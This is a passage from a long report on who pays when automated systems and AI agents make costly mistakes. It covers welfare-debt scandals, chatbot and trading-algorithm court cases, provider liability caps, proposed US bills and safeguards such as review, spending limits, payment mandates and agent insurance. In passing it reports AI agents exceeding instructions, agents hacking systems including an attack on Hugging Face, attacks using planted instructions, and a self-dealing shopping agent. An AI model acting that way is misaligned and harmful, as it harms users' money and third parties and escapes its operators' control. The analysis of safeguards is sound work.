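States are generally immune from claims for damages in federal court, so the federal lawsuit was against individual officials and the companies that had worked on MiDAS. Officials can usually avoid such claims unless they violated a clearly established right. In 2019 a federal appeals court refused to dismiss the due process claim on that ground, because the right to notice and a hearing was already clearly established. The ruling allowed the case to continue but did not decide whether the officials were liable.

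As private companies, the contractors can be liable for a constitutional violation only if they acted closely enough with the state, and the claimants also have to trace their losses to the contractors' work. The agency could blame the software, and the companies could reply that they had built what the agency ordered. The contractors are not publicly known to have made a payout comparable to the state's.

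Claimants did better against the state in its own courts. In 2022 a divided Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could seek damages from the agency under the state constitution. The state then agreed to pay $20 million, on top of earlier refunds. Split evenly among the 40,000 people accused, that would be only $500 each, although not all of them qualified for a share.

The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021, which looks like a heavier sanction than anything in Australia or Michigan, but an election was due two months later anyway. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won it, and he led the next government. Two politicians who had held relevant posts lost more. Eric Wiebes resigned as a minister with immediate effect, and Lodewijk Asscher gave up the leadership of the Labour Party. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal case against the tax authority.

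The Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data and €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, so one part of the state paid another.

Recognised victims in the Netherlands receive at least €30,000, far more than most Australians will get. By 2025 about 70,000 parents had applied and the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 of them, well above early estimates of the number affected. The minimum payments alone therefore cost at least:

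40,000 × €30,000 = €1.2 billion

Many families with larger losses have waited years for a full assessment, and the expected total cost has grown to many billions of euros.

Only public money could realistically fund payments on this scale, since six Australian officials could not have paid A$475 million between them. But the payments do little to deter the next official from taking a shortcut, because the money comes years later from taxpayers, including the victims. If officials were personally liable for every mistake, fear might lead them to delay payments to people who are entitled to them. Disciplinary rules could target officials who ignore legal warnings without threatening those who make honest errors.

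### A chatbot's promise

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told him that he could claim the bereavement discount after travelling. One of the airline's arguments to the tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* was that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on what it told him. The correct policy was on another page of the site, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one page against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

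The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, so it does not bind other courts. Dickinson Wright expects US courts to reach the same result under two existing rules. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, lets an "electronic agent" make a binding contract even if no person reviewed the contract.

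*Moffatt* is well known but narrow, because it concerned only a false statement by a company's own chatbot to the company's own customer. The tribunal did not have to decide who pays when a customer's agent makes the mistake, or whether Air Canada could recover its loss from the company that supplied the chatbot. The claim also depended on a lack of reasonable care, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a better defence, at least where the false statement was not part of a contract.

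### A trade at 250 times the market price

*Quoine v. B2C2* concerned what happens when two programs make a contract that no reasonable person would have agreed to. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine cut off the exchange's market price data, and most orders disappeared. B2C2's programmer had set the program to use a price of 10 bitcoin for one ether when it could not find enough orders, although the normal price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

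Quoine's system then forced some customers to buy ether to close their positions, and B2C2's program sold it to them at about the fallback price. B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether:

- at the normal price, 309 × 0.04 = about 12 bitcoin
- at the fallback price, 309 × 10 = 3,090 bitcoin

Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms stated that completed orders were irreversible. B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

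Quoine argued that the contracts were void because of a mistake. Under the law the court applied, a mistake by one side can undo a contract if the other side knew about it. But programs made the trades, and no person on either side was aware of them as they happened. In 2020, a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal held that what mattered was what the programmer knew, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. The majority rejected Quoine's argument because the programmer had chosen the fallback price as protection in an unusual market, and had neither expected buyers to trade at that price by mistake nor set out to exploit such a mistake.

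One judge, Lord Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would obviously have thought that something had gone badly wrong. This approach would have given the buyers a fairer-looking result but made automated contracts less certain.

The majority's test works because B2C2's program was deterministic (it always gave the same output for the same input) and one person had chosen the 10-bitcoin price. When an AI agent built on a language model makes a deal, there may be no one who chose the price. Suppose a company's agent offers $2,400 for a chair that costs $240, and the seller's agent accepts. A provider trained the seller's model, an employee wrote its instructions, and neither considered a chair selling for ten times its price. If only those people's knowledge counts, the buyer will nearly always be bound by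 the contract.

A language model can also leave evidence that B2C2's program could not. The seller's agent might write in its log that the price was probably an error, then accept it anyway. A court would have to decide whether to treat that sentence as the seller's knowledge, which *Quoine* does not settle.

### Why providers often escape

*Moffatt* and *Quoine* both concerned companies that ran automated systems in their own business. Contracts usually protect the provider that built the underlying model from most losses.

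Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) reports that suppliers typically offer their software "as is", with no promise that it is accurate or suitable for the customer's purpose. Their contracts often exclude liability for lost profits and indirect losses, which are common results of a mispriced product or a failed order, and cap liability for other losses at the fees the customer paid. These terms can apply even when the customer set up the agent correctly.

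Suppose a small business pays $200 a month for an agent, which sends $60,000 to the wrong supplier. If the contract caps liability at a year's fees, the most the business can recover from the provider is:

12 × $200 = $2,400, or 4% of the loss

OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's of June 2025 both cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions, according to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026). A business may also find it hard to prove its case, because the provider may hold the logs that show what the agent did.

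Providers have a reasonable defence of these caps. They cannot know whether a customer will use a $200 subscription to sort emails or to pay suppliers, and without a cap they would have to charge the first customer for the second one's risks. Software companies used similar terms long before AI agents existed. The defence is weaker when the provider advertises the product as able to handle payments. A large customer can sometimes negotiate a higher cap or a warranty, but a corner shop has to accept the standard terms.

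A contract cannot normally take away the rights of people who never agreed to it. If a bank uses a provider's model to refuse loans, a rejected applicant has no contract with the provider and may be able to sue it directly. US courts have begun to allow some claims of this kind. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court let a job applicant pursue a claim that a company supplying AI screening tools had acted as the employers' agent and could be liable for discrimination. The court did not decide whether any discrimination took place. Its ruling rested on employment law, so it would not automatically help someone complaining of a wrong payment.

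### Product liability stops short of lost money

Product liability could let people claim compensation despite the contract and without proving carelessness, because it makes a manufacturer answer for harm that a defective product causes. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, manufacturers cannot use a contract to exclude their liability to injured people. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning after its release, so a provider can't defend itself just by saying that its model changed after the sale.

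But the directive covers only death and personal injury (including medically recognised damage to psychological health), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes damage to property or data that people use only for professional purposes, and it leaves purely financial losses to national law.

The directive creates some odd distinctions. A family can claim the cost of restoring photographs that a defective agent deletes, but the directive gives them no claim for savings that the agent sends to a stranger. If losing the savings causes a diagnosed depression, they might be able to claim for the illness, though they would have to show that the defect caused it.

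US law has a comparable limit, the economic loss rule. It generally bars product liability claims for financial loss alone, without an injury or damage to property other than the product. The rule has exceptions and varies between states, but it is an obstacle to the New York enforcement attorney's suggestion of holding agent makers liable for their products.

The limit exists because courts worry that liability would otherwise have no natural end. A defective toaster can damage only a small number of kitchens, while one faulty price feed can cause losses to thousands of traders, their lenders and their customers. That concern is weaker when an agent pays the wrong builder, because there is one victim and the loss is the exact sum transferred.

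The EU also considered a directive that would have made fault easier to prove in claims about AI. It could have helped people recover some financial losses that national law already covered. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

### Is there ever nobody to blame?

Philosophers have asked whether machines can cause harm for which no one can fairly be blamed. The best-known argument that they can is in Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). We normally hold someone responsible for a machine only if they could understand and control what it does. A learning machine's behaviour changes with what it encounters, so its maker and operator may be unable to predict a particular action. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility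 do not cover everything they do.

The argument hardly applies to the welfare cases, because people chose Robodebt's method and lawyers had warned them about it. Nor does the argument fit Knight Capital well, because its engineers could have found the old code by looking. It applies much better to the trading algorithms that learned to avoid competing with one another, because nobody told them to and their owners might not have noticed.

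Madeleine Clare Elish described nearly the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Part of a car is designed to crumple in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. For instance, a pilot who takes over from an autopilot seconds before a crash may carry most of the blame.

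Citigroup's trader could easily have become a crumple zone in Elish's sense, because the bank could have blamed the episode on one person's carelessness. Regulators instead fined the firm for its weak controls. The trader did make a mistake, and Elish's idea is not an excuse for it. But an investigation that stopped with the trader would have left the same weak controls in place for the next one.

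The idea applies even better to customers who use AI agents. Under the banks' new terms, the account holder is responsible for an agent's mistakes even though she cannot inspect the model and may have given it a clear instruction. HMRC's staff were in a similar position when they opened Child Benefit enquiries without the payroll evidence.

Critics of the idea of a responsibility gap reply that someone always chose to use the system. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes a legal version of this argument. It argues that a company can be held responsible if it could have foreseen the kind of harm that might result, even if it could not have foreseen exactly how the accident would happen. Reports of agents exceeding their instructions have made that kind of harm foreseeable, so the unpredictability of agents gives companies a reason to take precautions and does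 not excuse them when harm occurs.

This reply is convincing about who should pay. The firm that runs a profit-seeking algorithm benefits from it and can switch it off, which is enough to justify charging the firm for the damage. The reply is less convincing about who deserves punishment. In large organisations, one team may design the system, another approve it and a third remove a check, without any of them seeing the whole process. Even in Robodebt, where the warnings were in writing, years of investigation produced findings of corrupt conduct against only two people, because it was difficult to prove what each person knew.

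Some lawyers would make deployers strictly liable, so that they pay for the harm their agents cause however careful they were. Blycha and colleagues warn that companies may stop using agents if they have no practical way to manage or insure that risk. That would be a serious loss if the agents were useful and low-risk, but it would be reasonable to stop using agents that nobody can safely give access to a bank account.

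### What Congress has proposed

The best-known US proposal of 2026, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would do almost nothing about financial mistakes. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced it on 1 October, after a series of break-ins by OpenAI's agents. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the act as making operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents.

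The bill builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* explains that an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to build in reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. The attorney general and the states could also sue to stop them.

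This would fill a gap, because the present law generally requires someone to have acted intentionally or knowingly. The bill could help a customer whose money disappeared because someone else's agent broke into her bank. Hawley argued for it with the example of an agent that shuts down a bank so that people cannot get their money, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. That is a financial harm, but it is not a misreading of an instruction about money. An agent that uses its owner's login to wire $40,000 instead of $4,000 has not obviously hacked anything. Robodebt, Knight's router and the lender that misread the nurse's pay did not obviously hack anything either.

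Two other bills come closer. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, would class AI systems as products, so that people could bring product liability claims when the systems cause harm. The announcement from Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, does not limit these claims to hacking. How much the bill would help someone who lost only money would depend on how the law defined harm and whether courts still applied the economic loss rule.

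Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July, the day OpenAI reported that its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The draft he had circulated in June would require records and give the companies behind some agents trustee-like duties that no contract could waive. These companies would have to act as a prudent person would, and could not profit at the expense of a user's financial accounts, according to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*.

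A duty of prudence might well cover the $40,000 wire, since a prudent assistant would check before paying ten times the deposit. The ban on self-dealing would cover the shopping agent that pays $450 for a $425 item because of a deal with the seller. However, Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, explains that the draft bill concerns agents that users authorise to act on online platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers. A customer of a small credit union might therefore get no protection from it. Goodman also points out that an agent cannot serve a user's interests unless it can tell what they are, which agents cannot yet do reliably.

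None of these bills is law, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more AI regulation. Judges may get guidance sooner from the American Law Institute, the private body that publishes the Restatements. In 2024 it began a project on principles of civil liability for AI. Such projects usually take years, and the principles would not bind any court, but judges often follow the institute's work when a question is new.

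### Naming a responsible person in advance

The UK already has a way to hold individuals responsible for failures at large financial firms. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016, financial firms must name a senior person responsible for each important part of the business. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, regulators can penalise the manager if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

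Regulators have used the regime after a technology failure. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts properly for weeks. The bank paid fines of £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to make sure that the bank properly supervised its main supplier, and he had to pay the fine himself.

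In a January 2026 report on AI, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the financial authorities for waiting to see what happened, and asked the Financial Conduct Authority to publish guidance by the end of the year. The committee wanted the guidance to explain how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance senior managers need before they can say they took reasonable steps.

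A manager cannot check every answer that a language model gives, and the model's provider may not reveal how it works. If regulators demanded a full understanding of the model, no manager could honestly approve one. If they accepted the provider's assurances, the rules would add little. A workable standard would probably cover things the manager controls, such as whether anyone tested the system on customers' vague requests, whether it had a spending limit, and who could switch it off.

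Senior managers could become crumple zones too, if firms gave them the title without the power to delay a launch. But they usually have far more influence than Citigroup's trader or HMRC's temporary staff, and their salaries partly reflect the responsibility. The regime covers financial firms and not government departments, so it leaves out the welfare systems described earlier. HMRC could drop its payroll check without any named person having to show that this was a reasonable step.

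## Which safeguards reduce the harm?

A senior manager who has to show that she took reasonable steps needs to know which steps work. She can judge a safeguard by which misreadings it catches, what it costs and how good the evidence for it is. Researchers have run experiments on human review and on how many questions agents should ask, and trading firms have long experience with order limits. Signed payment records, compensation schemes and reliability profiles for AI agents are newer. Most of the evidence for them comes from benchmarks and simulations, and some are untested.

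### Does human review catch the mistakes?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight. He argued that they rely on reviewers to tell when an algorithm is wrong, which people do badly. A review requirement can then do harm by making a faulty system look safe and giving its owner someone to blame. Green wanted agencies to produce evidence that their planned review works, and to get public approval, before they adopt a system.

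In 2019 Green and Yiling Chen asked people to make predictions about criminal defendants, with or without an algorithm's risk score. Two reviews disagree about whether the score made people more accurate. *Man and machine* (2026) reports that it did, though they were still much less accurate than the algorithm alone, while *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports no improvement. Both mention unequal effects by race.

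A newer experiment concerns debt lawsuits. When a creditor sues and the debtor does not respond, a US court can order payment by default judgment. Only 6% of people sued over debts in the Los Angeles court respond, so court staff are usually the only check on the creditor's claim. They must verify more than a dozen legal requirements in each case, and they spend about four minutes on it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 judgments that the court had granted to companies that buy unpaid debts. The court should have refused the claim outright in 4% of them, for example because the debt was too old, and should have reduced the amount in 10%.

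The researchers then randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without an AI assistant. The assistant recommended an answer on each of seven requirements and linked it to quotations from the case file. Average accuracy was:

- students alone: 88%
- the assistant alone: 93%
- students with the assistant: 94%

Students with the assistant also worked 26% faster, and their accuracy rose from 88% to 94%, which is good evidence that software can help a reviewer. The evidence that a reviewer improves an automated decision is weaker, because the assistant alone was 93% accurate and the difference of about one percentage point may be chance. The students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes, so they must also have rejected some of its correct advice, or their accuracy would have risen further.

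The benefit varied with the type of error. In 18 of the reviews, the creditor had asked for more than its original complaint allowed. Students with the assistant spotted 94% of these errors, and students without it spotted 61%. Each group missed three of the six cases with a gap in the debt's chain of ownership.

The students had advantages that court staff lack, including a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, although staff have more experience. Giving staff more time would not be very expensive. The court handles up to 30,000 of these requests a year, which takes 2,000 hours at four minutes each. The law students who prepared the study's answer key averaged 14.1 minutes a case, and at that pace the requests would take 7,050 hours. The difference is roughly three full-time jobs, in a court that Worledge and colleagues estimate may grant more than a thousand erroneous judgments a year.

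### When does review help?

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several conditions for useful oversight. Reviewers need to know that they may overrule the system and need practice on cases where it was wrong. They must not suffer for overruling it, for instance by missing a target for cases closed. They also need to see the system's confidence, reasons and limits when they decide.

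The earlier cases suggest reviewers also need evidence from outside the system, such as the nurse's payslips or HMRC's payroll records. The AI assistant in the court experiment at least showed students the original documents.

Even a reviewer with good evidence can stop looking at it, as Citigroup's trader did in dismissing hundreds of warnings. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes two ways to detect this. A bank could measure how long its reviewers take and how often they change or reject an agent's proposals. It could also plant wrong proposals, count how many the reviewers stop, and block the rest before they take effect. If a bank planted 40 wrong payments among a month's requests and reviewers stopped 14, it would know that they catch only about a third of such errors. Both methods are still proposals, and Hsu and colleagues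 want field trials to establish which results show that reviewers are paying attention.

Studies of reviewers at work are scarce. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most writing on the subject is conceptual or based on controlled experiments with artificial tasks. Nobody can yet say how often a reviewer in a bank or benefit office stops a wrong decision.

### When should an agent ask before acting?

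Asking the user is a form of human review in which the reviewer knows what the instruction meant. The cost is the interruption. An agent should ask when:

chance of misreading × loss > cost of interrupting

Suppose the chance of a misreading is 2%, a misreading would lose the whole amount, and an interruption costs the user $1 in time and annoyance.

- For a $30 purchase, 0.02 × $30 = $0.60, so the agent should go ahead.
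- For a $9,000 transfer, 0.02 × $9,000 = $180, so the agent should ask.

The agent should ask about the $30 purchase only if the chance of a misreading is above one in 30, and about the transfer only if the chance is above one in 9,000. The loss is often smaller than the amount paid, since a shop may take back a shirt and an honest builder may return an overpayment.

The rule also assumes that the answer will prevent the mistake. Asking is worth less if the user knows too little to answer well, as with first-time buyers of hiking boots. If the answer has a 50% chance of preventing the mistake, the question about the transfer is worth $90, which is still easily enough to justify asking.

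The agent itself usually has to estimate the chance of a misreading, which is a harder problem. In frame collapse, the agent gives no sign of having considered another interpretation, so its estimate may be close to zero. If it puts the chance at 0.01% when the true figure is 2%, it will value asking about the $9,000 transfer at 90 cents, less than the $1 cost of an interruption, and send the money. A provider can avoid this by measuring the error rate in tests and setting an amount above which the agent must always ask. At a 2% error rate and $1 per interruption, that amount is $50.

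Agents can also ask too many questions. A prompt meant to prevent frame collapse made one small model question users even about fully labelled data. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested a fixed limit on questions, which they call an interruption budget. They ran eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks with simulated customers who gave details only when asked. They measured the customer's effort by counting each question and adding more for any that were hard to read or unnecessary.

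| Questions allowed | Customer's effort | Task score (49.4 with no limit) | Benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | down 36% | down 2.8 points | 80% |
| 2 | down 52% | down 4.0 points | 71% |
| 1 | down 73% | down 7.1 points | 49% |

According to the paper's summary, agents kept 86–94% of their score under these limits. That figure understates the effect of the limits, because agents that asked nothing already earned much of the score. The last column is a better guide to what the customer loses.

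The models differed greatly in how well they used their questions. On telecom tasks with no limit on questions, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 on average and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Telling models to ask sparingly reduced the customer's effort by only 16%. Having agents also check each question against a record of the customer's earlier answers reduced it by another 13%. In shopping tasks, however, the check sometimes treated options on a product page as preferences the customer had stated.

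The scores don't reflect how much money is at stake, so the study can't show how many questions an agent should be allowed to ask about a payment. But confirmations that a firm's rules require don't count toward the limit, so a bank could allow an agent two optional questions and still make it confirm every $9,000 transfer. Real customers may also share more or less information than the simulated ones, and the amount shared affected the results in a smaller test.

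### Limits that work whatever the agent understands

Some safeguards do not require anyone to detect a misreading. They limit what the system can do, so they also work when the agent is confident and wrong. The table applies them to a household with $4,000 in its checking account, and to an agency that claims a debt:

| Limit | What it prevents | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
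| Read-only access | Any payment by the agent | The user makes every payment | Bad advice that the user follows |
| Separate account holding $300 | Losses above $300 | The user has to top it up | Mistakes within the $300 |
| Spending cap | Large payments | Big purchases need approval | Wrong payments below the cap |
| Delay before an irreversible payment | Mistakes that someone notices in time | Some payments arrive late | Mistakes that nobody notices |
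| No debt recovery before an appeal | Seizure of money over a disputed debt | The agency recovers real debts later | People who never appeal |

With a cap of $500 per payment, an agent can still empty the household's account in eight payments, so the user also needs a daily cap. A separate account limits the loss only if the agent cannot borrow or draw on an overdraft. The limit must also be set in software that the agent cannot change, and that software must block any payment over the limit. The market access rule for US brokers requires much the same of their controls.

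Hsu and colleagues grade an agent's possible actions largely by how hard they are to undo, from reading data to moving funds and creating further agents. On this scale, an agent that works alone but can only read data is safer than one that drafts a wire transfer for a person to approve with one click. This supports the policy of banks that block agents' payments but allow read-only connections, although their customers lose the convenience of automatic payments.

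A delay works best with a plain message such as "Your agent will send $9,000 to Oak Builders at noon tomorrow." Delaying only large payments to new payees would leave most transactions unaffected. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, but a misreading that involves no fraud would not normally qualify.

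For debts, the strongest precedent comes from US law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that a state must offer a hearing before it stops a person's welfare payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it held that the government could stop disability benefits without a full hearing first. The court weighed the person's interest, the risk of error and the cost to the government, which is similar to the rule for when an agent should ask.

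Suppose an agency claims $4,000 from each of 1,000 people, and 400 of them owe nothing. Collecting immediately takes $1.6 million from people who do not owe it. Waiting six months delays $2.4 million in valid debts, which at 4% interest costs the agency $48,000. The agency will also lose some money because a few real debtors move away or go bankrupt, but those losses would have to be very large before immediate collection looked fair.

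Safeguards that depend on an appeal don't help people who never respond, and 94% of people sued over debts in Los Angeles never did. California requires debt buyers to file evidence for their claims even when the debtor doesn't respond. A similar rule for benefit agencies would have stopped the Robodebt demands that were based on averaging alone. The Los Angeles audit shows that staff also need enough time to apply such a rule.

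### What does a signed payment mandate prove?

A signed mandate is a digital record of what a user allowed an agent to buy. The signature shows who approved the record and whether anyone has changed it since. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, describe two versions in Google's Agent Payments Protocol. If the user is present:

1. The agent chooses the goods, and the merchant signs a cart that fixes the items and price.
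2. The user sees the cart and approves it, which creates a signed "Cart Mandate".
3. The merchant and the payment company can check the signatures before the sale goes ahead.
4. A separate "Payment Mandate" can tell the bank or card network that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

If the user will be away, she signs an "Intent Mandate" in advance. This sets conditions, such as the type of goods and a maximum price. The merchant or payment company can still ask her for further confirmation.

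Mastercard's Verifiable Intent does a similar job with a chain of signed records. One record identifies the user's signing key, and another holds either the user's final choice or the limits on what the agent may choose. If the agent chooses, it signs separate records for the merchant and the payment network, so that each sees only what it needs. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, concentrates on identifying the agent, which signs its requests to the merchant.

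Mandates should catch an agent that exceeds a recorded limit. The shopper who told her agent not to buy a shirt would not have signed a mandate for the purchase, so a shop that required one would refuse the order. Mandates are much weaker when the record leaves something out. Suppose a user asks for a hotel in Springfield on Saturday for up to $200, because her sister is getting married there. The mandate records the city name, date and price limit. The agent books a room in Springfield, Illinois, but the wedding is in Springfield, Missouri. The signatures are valid and the booking meets every recorded condition.

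An article on Mondaq calls such purchases "misauthorized" because the user delegated something and the agent used a genuine account, but the result was not what she expected. The mandate may even weaken her case in a dispute, since the merchant can produce her signed approval of a hotel in Springfield.

Luitel suggests keeping the user's original words next to the structured limits and showing her those limits before the agent starts. A dispute investigator could then see that she had mentioned a wedding. Luitel also suggests attaching a temporary reference to each task so that the merchant, payment company and provider can match their records. This creates a privacy risk, because even a random reference can link a person's activity across companies. Google's protocol does not specify how long companies must keep the evidence.

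The signing technology can show that a record is intact, but an intact record is little evidence that users read the mandate carefully enough to notice a missing detail. Testing this would require an experiment with real shoppers. Experience with pop-up warnings suggests that many would simply click "approve".

### Paying for mistakes that get through

Hua, Peng and colleagues propose the Agentic Risk Standard, which arranges compensation before the agent starts work. Its simplest tool is escrow, in which a third party holds the agent's fee and releases it only if the work meets the agreed terms. Escrow is enough for a task such as writing a report, where the user risks only the fee.

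A transfer also puts the user's own money at risk, so the standard adds an underwriter, a firm that accepts the risk for a premium. The agent's provider may have to deposit collateral, which it loses if the agent fails. If the user declines the cover, she must confirm that she accepts the whole risk.

Suppose the underwriter thinks a $9,000 transfer has a 1% chance of failing, the provider's collateral covers 20% of the amount, and the underwriter adds 10% for costs and profit. The premium is:

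1% × $9,000 × 80% × 1.1 = $79.20

If the chance of failure is one in a thousand, the premium should be $7.92. The premium therefore depends on a failure rate that nobody has measured for agents handling ordinary people's money.

The researchers tested the standard only in a computer simulation of 5,000 jobs, with an assumed average failure rate of 15%. When the premium equalled the expected loss, users' average loss fell by 61%, but the underwriter lost money. Doubling the premium kept the underwriter solvent, but the share of jobs with cover fell from 45% to 13%, and users' average loss fell by only 24%. When the simulated underwriter missed every real risk, cover was so cheap that users bought it for 82% of jobs and the underwriter made enormous losses, so high uptake would be poor evidence that such a scheme is sound.

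Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, quotes the project's Chandler Fang as saying that finance has no way to handle these transactions except to pass all liability back to a human. The standard offers an alternative, but it pays only for failures that the signed agreement covers, and booking a hotel in the wrong Springfield might not be one of them.

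A separate group at Carnegie Mellon University, led by a different Hua, proposes verifiable agent insurance. A provider promises that its agent will follow a specific rule, such as paying only approved merchants, and deposits money to back the promise. Software keeps a signed log of the agent's actions. A user who suspects a violation posts a bond and files a claim. An independent verifier checks the log, and if the agent broke the rule, the user receives a payout fixed in advance. The user also wins if the provider does not produce the log within three days.

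The group built a working version and tested it on three benchmarks. It detected 63.6% of runs that contained violations, and 79.8% after the researchers made two of the benchmarks record permissions and other details in a structured form. But many of those violations were successful attacks with planted instructions, which it caught more than 90% of the time. On customer-service tasks, where agents broke the company's own rules, it caught only 18% at first and 60% with structured records. The 60% figure is more useful here because those tasks are closer to misreadings.

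The scheme raised false alarms in 6.7% to 7.4% of runs without a violation. In one such run, a user gave the agent his or her wife's email address and asked it to send her hotel details. The scheme flagged the email because the address appeared only in the user's message and not in the list of approved recipients, a weakness it shares with mandates.

False alarms could also make the scheme expensive. If 10,000 sessions contained ten violations, the better version would catch about eight at its overall detection rate. It would also flag about 740 sessions with no violation if its false-alarm rate carried over to ordinary use, and users could claim on those too. Recording a session costs less than a cent. The scheme covers only rules that software can check, so a provider could promise never to pay a particular account but could not promise to put money "somewhere safe".

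Ordinary insurance may not cover these losses. Verisk, which writes standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. In late 2025 several large insurers, including W. R. Berkley, also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims more broadly. General liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so a firm whose agent sends $60,000 to the wrong supplier would usually claim on its professional liability or crime policy instead. An AI exclusion in either of those would hurt the firm more than one in its general liability policy. Some specialist insurers have begun to sell cover for AI errors, but they too have little data on failure rates.

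### Profiles of what an agent can safely do

Hsu and colleagues' reliability profiles would give banks and regulators a standard description of each agent in use. A profile describes the agent's job, its customers, how independently it works, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it. Each profile covers the agent as a particular bank has set it up, because the same product is much riskier when it can make payments than when it can only read data.

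The evidence behind an agent's profile can come from the bank's own documents, the bank's tests, or an independent assessor's tests. The profile's overall rating equals the lowest rating among its four parts. An agent that fails a safety test can't receive a profile based on testing, however well it does on average. A significant change, such as a new model or wider access, can invalidate the profile until the bank retests the agent.

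A profile would be good at exposing gaps between policy and practice. If a bank's policy limits an agent to reading accounts but the agent's login also allows payments, comparing the documents with the settings should reveal the conflict. Similarly, if staff approve everything without looking, the bank must classify the agent as more independent than stated in its policy.

The profile addresses misreadings less directly. The proposed tests include unclear and conflicting instructions, but an agent can stay within its permitted actions and still pay the wrong builder. The September 2026 paper is a working draft, and banks have not yet shown that they can produce these profiles at a reasonable cost or that the results predict real incidents. The proposal is still timely for US banks, because in April 2026 their federal regulators left AI agents out of updated guidance on managing the risks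 of models.
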